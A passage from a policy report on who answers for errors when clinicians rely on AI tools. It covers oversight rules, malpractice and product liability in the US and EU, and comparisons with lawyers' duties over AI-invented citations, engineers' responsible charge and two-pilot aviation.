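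The same interest may influence the AMA's complaints about insurers, since physicians earn less when insurers refuse to pay. Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026) cites an AMA survey in which 61% of physicians were concerned that AI was leading to more refusals. Their concern does not show that AI caused the refusals.

The AMA's interest in protecting doctors' incomes doesn't make its position wrong. Consumer groups and state legislators don't share that interest, and many of them also want a clinician to make certain decisions. People from health systems, government, technology and patient groups also worked on the August framework, according to DiMe's *Defining the Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine*, although the AMA convened them with DiMe's help. A better objection is that the AMA asks for evidence about AI but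 not about physician review. One of its own councils has reported that AI's long-term effect on patients is still undetermined, according to AMA's *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*. The effect of a physician's review is also uncertain, and may be negative for some tools, so the AMA should be just as keen to measure it if it wants that review to be mandatory.

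The American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, also took a position in September 2026. Its three guideposts for doctors are relationality, self-governance and competence, according to ICT&health's *ACP sets ethical guideposts for AI in medical practice* (2026). These are sensible aims for an individual doctor, but self-governance doesn't give her control over a schedule that someone else has set.

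### What the person named in the rules gets in return

A person who has to catch a tool's errors needs time, information and authority. Regulators have done the most about information. The FDA asks developers to explain how they built and tested a tool, and Article 14 will require tools that their overseers can understand. But a busy radiologist may not have time to read the information developers have to provide.

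Formal rules protect a clinician's authority to reject an AI tool's answer reasonably well. The EU will require this authority, California gives the decision to a licensed professional, and no medical board would accept "the software told me to" as a reason. Employers threaten this authority more than software does. The FSMB spent two years examining how companies influence physicians' judgement, including by restrictive employment arrangements and utilisation review, and approved a report on it in May 2026, according to Hooper Lundy's *FSMB Sharpens Regulator Focus on Corporate Influence*. A radiologist may have full authority to reject the tool's answer and still worry about her contract if her department falls behind.

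These rules do very little to ensure that reviewers have enough time. None of them sets a minimum time for a review or requires a hospital or insurer to record how long its reviews take. A fixed minimum would be a poor rule, because an experienced radiologist may need seconds for one X-ray and ten minutes for the next, and a hospital could meet a two-minute minimum by having her wait. A regulator could instead require the hospital to show that its reviewers catch errors at the pace it sets, for example by adding, without notice, old cases where the tool is known to have been wrong. Managers would then have to justify the schedule with evidence, and a radiologist who thought it was too tight could point to the results.

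Under US rules, the device in the X-ray case would be regulated, the hospital would have plenty of advice, and the radiologist would have to answer to her licensing board. If the tool signed the report alone, the board would have no radiologist to question. From August 2028, an EU hospital would at least have to show that it chose a suitable overseer and supported her. Until then, the radiologist has the clearest duties of anyone in the case, while the managers who cut her reading time have the fewest.

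The table gives the position on 7 October 2026.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Force and status | What it asks of a human | Time, information and authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US decision-support test | Developer | Law, in force | A clinician can review the basis of the advice | Information; no protection from a tight schedule |
| FDA guidance, 29 January 2026 | Developer | Advice, current | The clinician relies on her own judgement | Detailed information; stricter treatment of tools for urgent decisions |
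| FSMB policy, 2024 | Nobody directly; guides the boards that license physicians | Advice, current | Give reasons for following or rejecting AI | Recommends that hospitals supply information; nothing on time |
| California SB 1120 | Insurer | Law, in force since January 2025 | A qualified professional decides on medical necessity | Authority and the patient's own records; no set time |
| State insurance laws of 2026 | Insurer | Law; in force in Washington, Iowa and Alabama, later in Colorado, Georgia, Utah and Illinois | Varies, from some human involvement to independent medical judgement | Some authority; no set time |
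| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Developer | Law; applies to medical devices from August 2028 | An overseer can understand, override and stop the tool | Information and the technical means to intervene |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer | Law; applies to medical devices from August 2028 | Competent, trained people oversee the tool | Authority and "necessary support", which may include time |
| UK medical radiation regulations | Hospital and its staff | Law, in force | A human signs each X-ray report | No set time |
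| GMC's *Good medical practice* | Doctor | Licensing standard, in force | Answer for decisions and report unsafe conditions | A duty to object, but no control of the schedule |
| World Health Organization guidance, 2021 | Nobody | Advice, current | Humans stay in control of medical decisions | Left to governments |
| AMA policies and framework, 2026 | Nobody outside the AMA | Advice, current | Physicians keep judgement and accountability | Calls for information and physician control; no set time |

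## Liability: who pays, and what changes when no clinician decides

A medical board can suspend a radiologist and a regulator can take a tool off the market, but neither step compensates the patient. To get compensation, the patient has to persuade a court, or an insurer worried about what a court would decide, that somebody owes it. The patient can claim negligence, arguing that someone was careless, or product liability, arguing that a product was defective, whether or not anyone was careless.

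### The X-ray case as negligence

To win a negligence claim, a patient generally has to prove four things:

1. The defendant owed the patient a duty of care.
2. The defendant breached the standard of care, the level of skill and attention that the law expects.
3. The breach caused the injury.
4. The patient suffered harm.

*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same test in the United States and Germany. The main difference is who applies it. In the United States, jurors with no medical training choose between the two sides' hired experts. German judges usually appoint an independent medical expert, whose opinion often decides the case.

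In the invented X-ray case, the radiologist clearly owed the patient a duty. Whether she breached the standard of care depends on how the court defines it. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer explain in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021) that US courts traditionally compare a doctor with what other doctors normally do, and that some now ask what a reasonable physician would do. If every radiologist in the region gives a cleared X-ray the same quick look, the traditional test favours her. Under the newer test, a jury could decide that all of them are careless.

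Causation may be harder to prove than carelessness. Suppose the patient's lawyer shows the first image to 100 unhurried radiologists and 30 of them see the shadow. The patient would probably lose, because civil courts usually require proof that the carelessness more likely than not caused the harm, and a careful reading would probably have missed the cancer too. If 70 of them see it, the patient still has to show that treatment fourteen months earlier would have improved the outcome.

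The patient could also sue the hospital. Hospitals usually have to pay for their employees' negligence, and a court could also find that the managers were negligent when they cut the reading time. Becker's Hospital Review lists unsafe deployment, weak training and failure to monitor a tool as possible grounds for such a claim. It also warns that a court cannot work out what caused the harm unless someone can reconstruct which version of the software ran and what it reported. If the hospital kept no record of this, the patient's case might be harder to prove.

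### The X-ray case as a defective product

In a product liability claim, the patient has to prove a defect, harm, and a causal link between them, but not that the developer was careless. A missed cancer doesn't necessarily prove that an X-ray tool is defective. Unlike an exploding candle, a tool with a known miss rate can miss a cancer while working exactly as its developer designed and described it.

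The patient's claim against the developer would be stronger if the tool missed more cancers than advertised, if an update had made it worse, or if the developer knew that the tool often missed shadows behind the heart and didn't warn hospitals. If the tool performs as promised, a single miss is weak grounds for a claim, and the patient might receive nothing from the developer even though the patient doesn't have to prove fault.

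### Why the usual treatment is the safe one

*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) considers what negligence law means for a doctor who receives AI advice. In its example, an AI tool recommends a dose of chemotherapy for a woman with ovarian cancer. The paper starts from the rule, as summarised by Radiology Business, that doctors are liable only if they fail to follow the standard of care and an injury results.

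The table applies that rule to every combination of right or wrong advice, a usual or unusual dose, and a doctor who follows or rejects the advice. The simplifying assumption is that the wrong dose always harms the patient and the right one never does.

| AI recommends | For this patient, that is | Doctor | Patient | Doctor liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual dose | Right | Follows | Unharmed | No |
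| Usual dose | Right | Rejects | Harmed | Yes |
| Usual dose | Wrong | Follows | Harmed | No |
| Usual dose | Wrong | Rejects | Unharmed | No |
| Unusual dose | Right | Follows | Unharmed | No |
| Unusual dose | Right | Rejects | Harmed | No |
| Unusual dose | Wrong | Follows | Harmed | Yes |
| Unusual dose | Wrong | Rejects | Unharmed | No |

The doctor is liable in the two cases where she gives the unusual dose and it harms the patient. HealthExec's summary of the article lists the same two cases. The AI's recommendation does not affect whether she is liable. If the AI correctly recommends the unusual dose and she gives the usual one, the patient is harmed but she is not liable.

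This can reward worse medicine. Suppose the usual dose harms 15 of every 100 patients and the dose an AI recommends harms only 10. A doctor who follows the AI could be liable to those 10, while one who gives the usual dose harms 15 and is liable to none. Price and colleagues concluded that the legally safest way to use AI was to confirm what doctors already do, though that gives up much of its potential benefit.

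The rule still made sense for new tools. Judges and jurors cannot easily decide which chemotherapy dose is best, so they need a standard to compare the doctor's choice with, and the usual treatment has at least been tried on many patients. The rule also discourages doctors from experimenting. It harms patients more once there is good evidence that a tool's unusual advice is better.

The standard of care can change, however. Price and colleagues expected doctors to be able to cite an AI's advice in their defense well before courts held anyone liable for rejecting it. If most doctors use a tool, a doctor who doesn't use it departs from normal practice. A court that asks what a reasonable physician would do could fault a doctor for not using a tool even before most doctors adopt it, if the tool is affordable and clearly better. After a trial like MASAI, for example, a woman whose cancer was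 missed by a radiologist reading alone might argue that the clinic should have used AI support. One trial doesn't automatically create a duty to use the software, but a specialist society's recommendation would strengthen her argument.

### What potential jurors think of the doctor

Tobia and colleagues tested these predictions on potential jurors. In March 2020, about 2,000 US adults each read one version of the ovarian cancer case. The AI recommended either the usual dose, 900 mg every three weeks, or an unusual one, 4,500 mg. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. A higher rating meant a lower risk of liability.

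Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with US and German adults, and with German physicians standing in for court-appointed experts. The table gives the average ratings, rounded to one decimal place.

| Participants analysed | Usual dose advised, accepted | Usual dose advised, rejected | Unusual dose advised, accepted | Unusual dose advised, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
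| US adults, 2020 (1,356) | 5.8 | 3.9 | 5.1 | 4.6 |
| US adults, repeat study (1,202) | 5.5 | 4.7 | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| German adults (1,358) | 5.2 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| German physicians (248) | 6.0 | 5.3 | 6.1 | 5.8 |

As Price and colleagues would have predicted, all four groups judged a doctor more harshly for rejecting advice to give the usual dose than for accepting it. But a doctor who rejected unusual advice and gave the usual dose was rated slightly lower in 2020 than one who accepted it, and the two ratings did not differ significantly in the later samples. Potential jurors seem to consider both normal practice and the AI's advice, so giving the usual treatment may not protect a doctor who rejects that advice.

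Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law need not discourage the use of AI. That seems reasonable for this case, but the effect, though in the same direction, was smaller in the repeat study. When the AI recommended the usual dose, US participants in 2020 rated accepting its advice 1.9 points higher than rejecting it, compared with 0.7 points in the repeat study. Public attitudes may have changed, or the difference may come from how the researchers recruited and questioned people.

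Both experiments also left out much of a real trial. Participants heard no opposing experts, and researchers told those in the later study that the doctor's decision had caused the harm, often the hardest part to prove. Tobia and colleagues excluded about a third of those who finished the survey, mostly for failing comprehension checks. A real court can't exclude jurors for misunderstanding the case, but the results were similar with everyone included. We also can't tell from an average rating how often a jury would find a doctor liable.

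### When the software saw what the radiologist missed

A 2025 study by Baird, Bernstein and colleagues tested how an AI's findings affect people's judgments of a radiologist who misses an abnormality. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, 652 people read about a missed brain bleed and 682 about a missed cancer. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions of the case. One version didn't mention AI. In the others, the AI had either found the abnormality or missed it too, and some participants also learned how often the AI was wrong.

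Participants then decided whether the radiologist had met her duty of care. The table shows the share who thought she had not, and so sided with the patient.

| What participants learned | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
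| AI found it, but half of its warnings are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

In the brain bleed case, a correct AI warning raised the share of participants who sided with the patient by nearly 17 percentage points compared with no AI, a statistically significant increase. When the AI also missed the bleed, slightly fewer sided with the patient than without AI, but that difference could easily be chance. Telling participants the AI's error rates helped the radiologist whether the AI had caught the problem or missed it, although much less in the cancer case. Bernstein suggests in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that without this information people tend to think of AI as "magic".

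Participants may have been too lenient on the radiologist once they knew about the false alarms. Even if half of a tool's warnings are wrong, a one-in-two chance of a brain bleed is a good reason to look again. A patient's lawyer would surely point this out, and a defence lawyer would reply that the radiologist did look and judged this warning to be false. Participants heard neither argument, and they answered individually after a short description, whereas a jury discusses the evidence.

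The order of work also matters to potential jurors. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a 2026 experiment by members of the same group, in which 282 participants considered a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. In one version, she looked at the scan once, after the AI's warning. In the other, she read it before she saw the warning and again afterwards.

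AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that 106 of 142 participants (about 75%) thought a radiologist who did a single reading had failed in her duty, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) when she did two. The 53% is close to the 56% in the earlier study's version without AI. Two readings therefore seemed to remove most of the extra blame for disagreeing with the AI, although the experiment did not test cases that the AI had missed.

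However, if a radiologist reads every scan twice and the first reading takes as long as an ordinary one, the AI cannot save her any work. The hospital would then be paying for legal protection, and perhaps for better detection, but not for speed. A radiologist who reads each scan only once can protect herself more easily by agreeing with every warning. Baird points out that patients then face anxiety and unnecessary tests, and everyone pays for the extra care.

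In the X-ray case, the tool and the radiologist both missed the shadow. If real juries behave like these participants, the tool's mistake won't hurt her defence much, and its low miss rate might help, since it suggests the shadow was hard to see. Her case would be harder to defend if the tool had marked the shadow, even if she had then looked at the image much more carefully.

### What changes in Europe in December 2026

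The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive, explicitly counts software as a product. It covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still applies to products that reached the market earlier, so a patient who discovers a missed cancer in 2028 could still have to rely on the old rules.

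A product is defective under the new directive if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts have to consider how the developer presented it, how people could foreseeably use it, and whether it keeps learning after the sale. If a product is meant to prevent damage, they must also consider any failure to do so. These rules give the patient in the X-ray case some good arguments. The developer could probably foresee that hospitals would buy a fast tool to save time and that radiologists would check its output quickly. But a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists, and the directive doesn't require a tool to catch every cancer.

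Several other provisions would help the patient:

- If the claim is plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test results. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If technical complexity makes the claim excessively difficult to prove, the patient may only have to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court then presumes it, and the developer can try to prove otherwise.
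- The developer cannot reduce what it owes the patient by pointing to somebody else's mistake. If the tool was defective and the radiologist also read the image badly, the patient can recover the full amount from the developer. The developer may be able to claim part of it back from the hospital under national law.
- A contract cannot limit or exclude the developer's liability to the patient. A cap like the $200 one in Doctronic's original terms would have no effect on a claim under the directive.

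The developer would not be liable if it could prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although countries may remove this defence. Makers of opaque software may be tempted to use it often. It should fail if a test on a few thousand more X-rays would have revealed the problem, because the defence depends on what anyone could have known, not on what the developer checked. A developer who can still update the software also remains liable for defects that an update causes or a missing safety update leaves unfixed.

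Hospitals are not usually liable under the directive, because it covers manufacturers, importers and others in the supply chain. But a hospital that builds an AI tool for its own use could count as the manufacturer, and so face liability it would not usually have for a tool it bought.

A patient who sues the hospital or the radiologist for negligence still has to rely on national law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made some such claims easier to bring. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) describes the directive's aim as stronger procedural protection for people who sue. The Commission saw no prospect of agreement between member states and formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025). A European patient will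 therefore get more help with evidence against the company that made the tool than against the managers who cut the reading time.

The new rules may also take effect late in many countries, because governments must first put them into national law. According to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), only Hungary and Croatia had finished about two months before the deadline, and 13 countries had reported no significant progress. The directive does not apply in Great Britain. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, has provisionally proposed counting software and AI systems as products there too, and is taking responses until 14 January 2027.

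A World Health Organization survey of its European region, published in November 2025, found even less law written specifically for AI in health care. Becker's Hospital Review reports that only four countries, fewer than one in ten, had liability standards for errors by an AI system. Patients in countries without such standards can still sue under ordinary negligence law, but it is hard to predict who will have to pay. Countries in the survey named legal uncertainty as the leading barrier to adopting AI.

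### Three tools that can act without a clinician

When no clinician reviews a case, the patient cannot sue a clinician for negligently misreading it. The claim has to concern the product or an earlier decision, such as the hospital's choice to use it. Who pays then depends heavily on who set the tool's limits and who agreed to take the cases it cannot handle. Three US examples divide these tasks differently.

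Liability is clearest in autonomous screening for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye caused by diabetes. The FDA authorised the first such system, IDx-DR (now LumineticsCore), in 2018. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software decides, without a specialist reading the photographs first, whether the patient should see an eye specialist or be tested again in a year.

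The developer set the threshold for a referral, and the FDA's authorisation limits which patients the clinic may test. The clinic handles photographs that the software can't read and makes sure patients get their referrals. The developer has accepted liability for wrong results, including missed disease, when clinics use the system as intended. The clinic is responsible if it tests someone outside the approved group or never sends the referral.

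This division works partly because the task is narrow. The software gives one of two answers, and a trial can measure how often each is wrong, so an insurer can estimate what the errors will cost. Suppose such a tool tests 100,000 patients a year and two of them win damages averaging $250,000. The developer or its insurer pays $500,000, or $5 per test, plus legal and administrative costs. The developer will presumably add this cost to the price.

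A hospital that compares the tool with a human reader should include this $5 and the human reader's malpractice costs. Otherwise the tool may look efficient only because someone else is paying for its errors. For example, if the contract makes the radiologist liable for everything, the developer can charge less and her insurer covers the difference.

UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in 2025, tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take. The clinician sets the targets and limits, and the software chooses doses within them. It may also withhold advice or direct the patient to seek help, according to Hindustan Times. One decision by the clinician therefore governs many later doses, and somebody has to be available when the software tells the patient to seek help.

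FDA clearance doesn't settle who pays for a wrong dose. Suppose a clinician allows up to 40 units, the software recommends 38, and the patient's blood sugar falls dangerously low. If no careful clinician would have allowed so much for this patient, the claim is mainly against her. If 40 was a sensible limit but the software misread the patient's glucose records, the claim is mainly against the developer. Liability is harder to assign if the patient became ill and needed less insulin, the software had no way to detect this, and the clinician had not looked at the limit for six months. She and the developer could each reasonably say the other should have planned for it, so they would do better to settle this in the contract before the first dose.

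In Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals, Doctronic's software works within conditions the company agreed with the state. For now, physicians review each renewal and handle the exceptions, and a patient harmed by a renewal could sue the physician who approved it. Doctronic's terms exclude liability and cap damages, and Utah's AI office has proposed that the company drop both provisions by the time physicians stop reviewing each case. If it doesn't, patients would lose both the physician's check and most of the compensation they could claim.

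Utah's promise not to enforce some of its licensing and pharmacy rules protects the company from state regulators, but whether the company will pay a harmed patient is a separate question.

### Insurance and the American Medical Association's position

Doctors rarely pay large awards themselves, because they have malpractice insurance. Price and colleagues advised them to ask their insurers whether a policy covers care based on AI advice in the same way as other care, and whether it treats opaque tools differently. Insurers can also change how doctors work. Given the experiment on reading order, an insurer might offer a lower premium to radiologists who read each scan before seeing the AI's answer. That could improve oversight more than a general reminder to be careful, as long as the hospital also gave radiologists time to read the scans first.

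The AMA holds that liability for physicians who use AI should be limited and should follow existing malpractice law, according to Imaging Technology News (2023). Its policy on autonomous systems since 2019 has been that developers are best placed to manage liability for system failures and misdiagnoses and must accept it, for instance by carrying insurance. The AMA also holds that an organisation should be liable if it requires physicians to use a tool and this prevents them from reducing the risk.

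Physicians benefit from this position, but there is a good argument for it. A developer can test its software on a million images and correct a fault for every hospital at once. A physician who never sees the case cannot prevent the error, so making her pay would not make anyone safer. By the same reasoning, if the hospital in the X-ray case required the radiologist to use the tool on a schedule that left no time to check it, much of the liability would move from her to the hospital.

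But the developer shouldn't have to pay for everything. A hospital that never has to pay may not check whether a new scanner has made the software less accurate. The arrangement for eye screening avoids this because the clinic remains liable for its own part. Still, a patient shouldn't have to work out each party's share before getting any money. The directive offers a practical solution by letting the patient recover the full amount from one liable company, which then pursues the others.

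### What money leaves undone

A patient who can no longer work needs an income more urgently than an apology, and an insurer can provide that income without knowing anything about medicine. Paying compensation is probably the easiest of a professional's responsibilities to transfer to a company. A developer with enough insurance may even be better able to pay than a doctor.

Suppose the developer in the X-ray case offers the patient $400,000 and the patient accepts. Most malpractice claims end in a settlement, usually out of the public record. The developer may never have to explain why the software missed the shadow, and the hospital may never mention that it had cut the reading time. Even under the EU directive, a patient who settles early may learn very little, because a court orders disclosure only for someone who is suing, limits it to what is necessary and proportionate, and can keep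 trade secrets confidential.

The threat of liability can make people less willing to talk to the patient, who may not get an apology because the hospital's lawyers may worry that a court would treat it as an admission of fault. If an apology does come, the patient may care who makes it, and a letter from the developer's insurer is a poor substitute for a conversation with the manager who set the schedule.

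Paying compensation does not discipline anyone either. If the radiologist had been signing reports without looking at them, her other patients would need the medical board to find out. Insurance can make the problem worse because it spreads the cost of careless work among many careful doctors. An insurer could raise her premium but could not stop her from practising.

Liability gives a developer some reason to correct its software, but perhaps not enough. Suppose a fault leads to three settlements a year of $400,000 each, and fixing it would cost $5 million. A developer that expects to replace the product in two years would pay $2.4 million in settlements, so it saves money by leaving the fault alone. Many injured patients also never sue, often because they don't know that software contributed to their injury, so the developer may pay for only a small part of the harm.

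Besides money, the patient could ask in a settlement for a written explanation, a meeting with the medical director and a review of other X-rays that the tool cleared in the same month. The review might matter most, since the tool may have missed the same kind of shadow in people who still think they are healthy. But a patient with cancer and large bills is in a weak position to insist on it, and has little reason to suspect that the tool missed anyone else.

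## How law, engineering, aviation and public administration assign responsibility

A patient who settles a claim has a report with a radiologist's name on it, but may never learn how much the radiologist checked. Lawyers, engineers and airline captains also take responsibility for work that machines or junior colleagues helped to produce. Each profession has rules about who signs or commands, what that person must do first and what happens after an error. The rules differ partly because some work is much easier to check than other work.

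### Law: a citation takes minutes to look up

A lawyer who files a document in a US federal court certifies under Rule 11 of the civil procedure rules that, after reasonable inquiry, she believes existing law supports it. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) explains how lawyers' existing duties apply to generative AI. Under the opinion, lawyers must know that these tools make mistakes and must check their output, and how much checking is enough depends on the tool and the task. A firm's managers must set clear policies on using the tools. The opinion is only advice, but it interprets model rules that most states have adopted in some form.

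Under Opinion 512, a lawyer who bills by the hour and spends 15 minutes instructing an AI tool may charge for that time and for reviewing the draft, but not for the hours she would once have spent writing it. The client gets the saving and the lawyer is still paid for a careful review, an arrangement the radiologist in the X-ray case did not have.

Language models sometimes invent the court decisions they cite. *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (Sharp, 2025) dealt with two English cases in which lawyers had submitted invented citations to a court. In one, a trainee barrister acting for a homeless man cited five decisions that do not exist. She denied using AI, and the court never established where the citations came from. A search of the National Archives' website would have exposed them. When the council's solicitor asked about them, her side called them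 "cosmetic errors". A judge ordered her and the law centre that had instructed her to pay £2,000 each.

The other case was a claim for £89.4 million. Of 45 citations put before the court, 18 were to decisions that do not exist, and one of the fakes carried the name of the judge hearing the claim. The client had done the research with AI tools and other online sources, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking it.

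Sharp held that lawyers who rely on research done with AI must check it against an authoritative source, whether they or someone else did the research. They have the same responsibility for a trainee's work. The client accepted the blame, but this did not excuse his solicitor. A paralegal who had passed every query to her supervisor was not at fault.

The court also considered the responsibility of people other than those who had signed. It found enough evidence to consider contempt proceedings against the trainee but decided not to start them, partly because the proceedings could not have addressed possible failings by those who trained and supervised her. Instead, it asked her regulator to examine the supervision. It added that in future cases judges would ask whether heads of chambers and managing partners had taken practical steps to prevent such errors.

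### Why penalties have not ended the errors

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database of court decisions worldwide that found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material. It listed about 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 1,398 by May 2026. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), published in October, gives 2,203 for what appears to be the same database, including 1,264 from 2026. The other 939 are from earlier years, over 200 more than the database held in December 2025, so some of the growth comes from older cases that Charlotin added late. Even so, the number of new cases has clearly risen.

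Most of these decisions did not end in a heavy penalty. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted the US entries on 12 October. Lawyers were involved in 587 and people representing themselves in 885. Of the lawyers' cases, 116 recorded a professional sanction and 158 recorded a sum of money. The median sum was $3,000 and the largest was about $110,000. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) stresses that sanctions depend on the facts, and that courts have been harsher when lawyers made many errors or were evasive about them.

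A lawyer who skips the check may therefore expect to lose little. Suppose she files 20 documents a year with 15 citations each, and takes five minutes to find and read the relevant passage of each decision. Checking takes 25 hours a year, worth $7,500 at $300 an hour. If she had a one-in-ten chance of a $3,000 penalty, her expected loss would be $300. The one-in-ten figure is invented, since nobody knows how many bad citations courts miss, and she could also lose her reputation and licence. But a modest fine that courts rarely impose gives her little reason to spend 25 hours checking.

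Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examined 114 US cases up to October 2025 and found that in many of them the lawyer hadn't understood that AI tools could be wrong. Ninety percent of the firms involved were solo practices or had no more than 25 lawyers. The paper doesn't compare this with the share of such firms in the profession, which is also large. Still, a fast tool helps overworked lawyers with no support staff the most, and they have the least time to check its output. People who represent themselves often can't afford a lawyer, and the threat of professional discipline doesn't deter them.

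In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Elrod (2026) wrote for a US federal appeals court that lawyers could no longer plead ignorance of the risk of using AI, if they ever could. The court ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 for a brief with 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements, and for being less than open about how they got there. Two years earlier, the court had considered making lawyers certify that a human had checked any AI-written text, but decided against it because lawyers already had to submit accurate documents. California's state bar and Texas have since proposed more explicit rules, but a lawyer who already signs filings without checking them could easily do the same with a certification. Sharp likewise concluded that publishing guidance was not enough.

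The errors have also become harder to find. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports an analysis by the company LawDistrict of 3,609 errors, of which 53% were invented cases, 26% were misrepresentations of real cases and 20% were false quotations. A lawyer can find out within a minute that a case doesn't exist, but she has to read a real case to find out that it doesn't support her argument. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) warns that software that only confirms a case exists would miss this kind of error. Checking a brief with 60 citations would take ten hours at ten minutes per citation, compared with one hour at a minute per citation.

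Better software has not eliminated AI errors in legal work either. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) found no consistent fall in the rate of invented citations across GPT models. A 2025 study cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) found that research tools sold to lawyers erred in 17% to 33% of cases, even though they look up real documents before answering. Newer versions may well be better. According to AEI, a US think tank, another federal appeals court ruled in April 2026 that the duty to verify applies whatever tool a lawyer uses.

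Some lawyers also leave the checking to software. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a New York lawyer who put his brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. Fourteen of the 60 cases he cited did not exist. He filed more false citations while the court was deciding how to respond to the earlier ones. The judge entered a default judgment against his client, who lost without a trial, and in October 2026 ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

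In a lawsuit, the opposing side has a strong reason to look up every citation, and the judge may do so too. Medicine mostly lacks this safeguard, since no opposing side re-reads a patient's X-ray. California's Court of Appeal has refused to compensate opposing lawyers who failed to alert it to fabricated citations. The safeguard is still imperfect, as Charlotin lists a Georgia case in which both a prosecutor and a judge had relied on fabricated decisions.

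### Engineering: being in charge before signing

In the United States, a licensed professional engineer has to seal the plans for most large structures. State laws let her do this only if she was in "responsible charge" of the work, which they typically define as direct control and personal supervision. The National Society of Professional Engineers holds, in its position statement on responsible charge, that the engineer must be involved from conception to completion, and that reviewing finished drawings she had no part in developing is not enough.

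This is a stricter standard than lawyers face. A lawyer may sign a brief that somebody else wrote if she checks it properly, because she can look up its sources. A finished drawing doesn't show which loads the designer considered or which alternatives he rejected, so an engineer may have to redo much of the work to check it thoroughly.

In 1981, two walkways at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City collapsed, killing 114 people, after the engineering firm approved the steel fabricator's drawings without calculating whether the walkways' connections would hold. In the original design, both walkways hung from the same long rods, one above the other. The fabricator replaced each long rod with two shorter ones, so that the lower walkway hung from the upper one. The connections under the upper walkway then had to carry the weight of both, roughly twice the intended load. Two engineers lost their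 Missouri licences. They argued that engineers customarily left such connections to the fabricator, but a state appeals court upheld the discipline in 1988.

The society's ethics board applied the same standard to AI in its Case 24-02. In this hypothetical case, an engineer uses one AI tool to draft a report and another to produce plans for changes to groundwater infrastructure. He reviews the report thoroughly but the plans only at a high level, and the client finds wrong dimensions and missing safety features in them. The board objected to the engineer's failure to keep responsible charge of the plans, not to AI drafting tools themselves.

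The requirements of responsible charge are less clear when software proposes the design itself. An engineer has arguably directed the work if she sets the loads and materials, compares several of the software's proposals and recalculates the critical connections, but she hasn't if she types in a request and seals the first result. The standard therefore lets her save time on drawing but much less on engineering judgement.

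A radiologist who glances at an AI's report and signs it would not meet this standard. One who reads the image before seeing the AI's answer probably would, but much of the time saving would disappear, as with the double readings in the malpractice experiment.

### Aviation: measuring what the second pilot adds

Under international aviation rules, the pilot in command has final authority over the aircraft. She and the other pilot monitor the flight as it happens rather than rechecking the autopilot's calculations. This work is easy for hours, then may require a correct decision within seconds.

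Airlines and regulators do not rely on a pilot's authority alone. EU rules generally limit a pilot to 100 flying hours in any 28 days, and airline pilots regularly have to handle failures in a simulator. Before an aircraft enters service, its manufacturer has to show that the minimum crew can manage the workload. Hospitals rarely have to show that a radiologist's reading list is manageable.

Aviation doctors have also put a number on the value of a second pilot. A traditional guideline, the 1% rule, allows a pilot to fly in a two-person crew if the risk of sudden incapacity is no more than 1% a year. A year has 8,760 hours, so this is about one in a million per hour. The rule assumes that about a tenth of flying time is critical, mainly take-off and landing, and that the other pilot would fail to take over safely in one of every 100 emergencies during that time. The estimate of one in 100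 draws on simulator studies. The risk of a fatal accident per flying hour is then:

**1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000**

Without a second pilot, nobody could take over at any point in the flight, so the last two factors drop out of the calculation. The risk rises a thousandfold, to one in a million. These figures are rough, but they estimate how much safety the second pilot adds, and researchers can find out if they are wrong.

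Aircraft makers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise on long flights while the other rests. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned research on the idea and published the findings in 2025. The researchers could not sufficiently demonstrate that, with current cockpits, these flights would be as safe as those with two pilots at the controls. A lone pilot might fall ill or become drowsy without anybody noticing, and would have no colleague to catch a mistake. The resting pilot would also need time to wake up fully and understand the situation.

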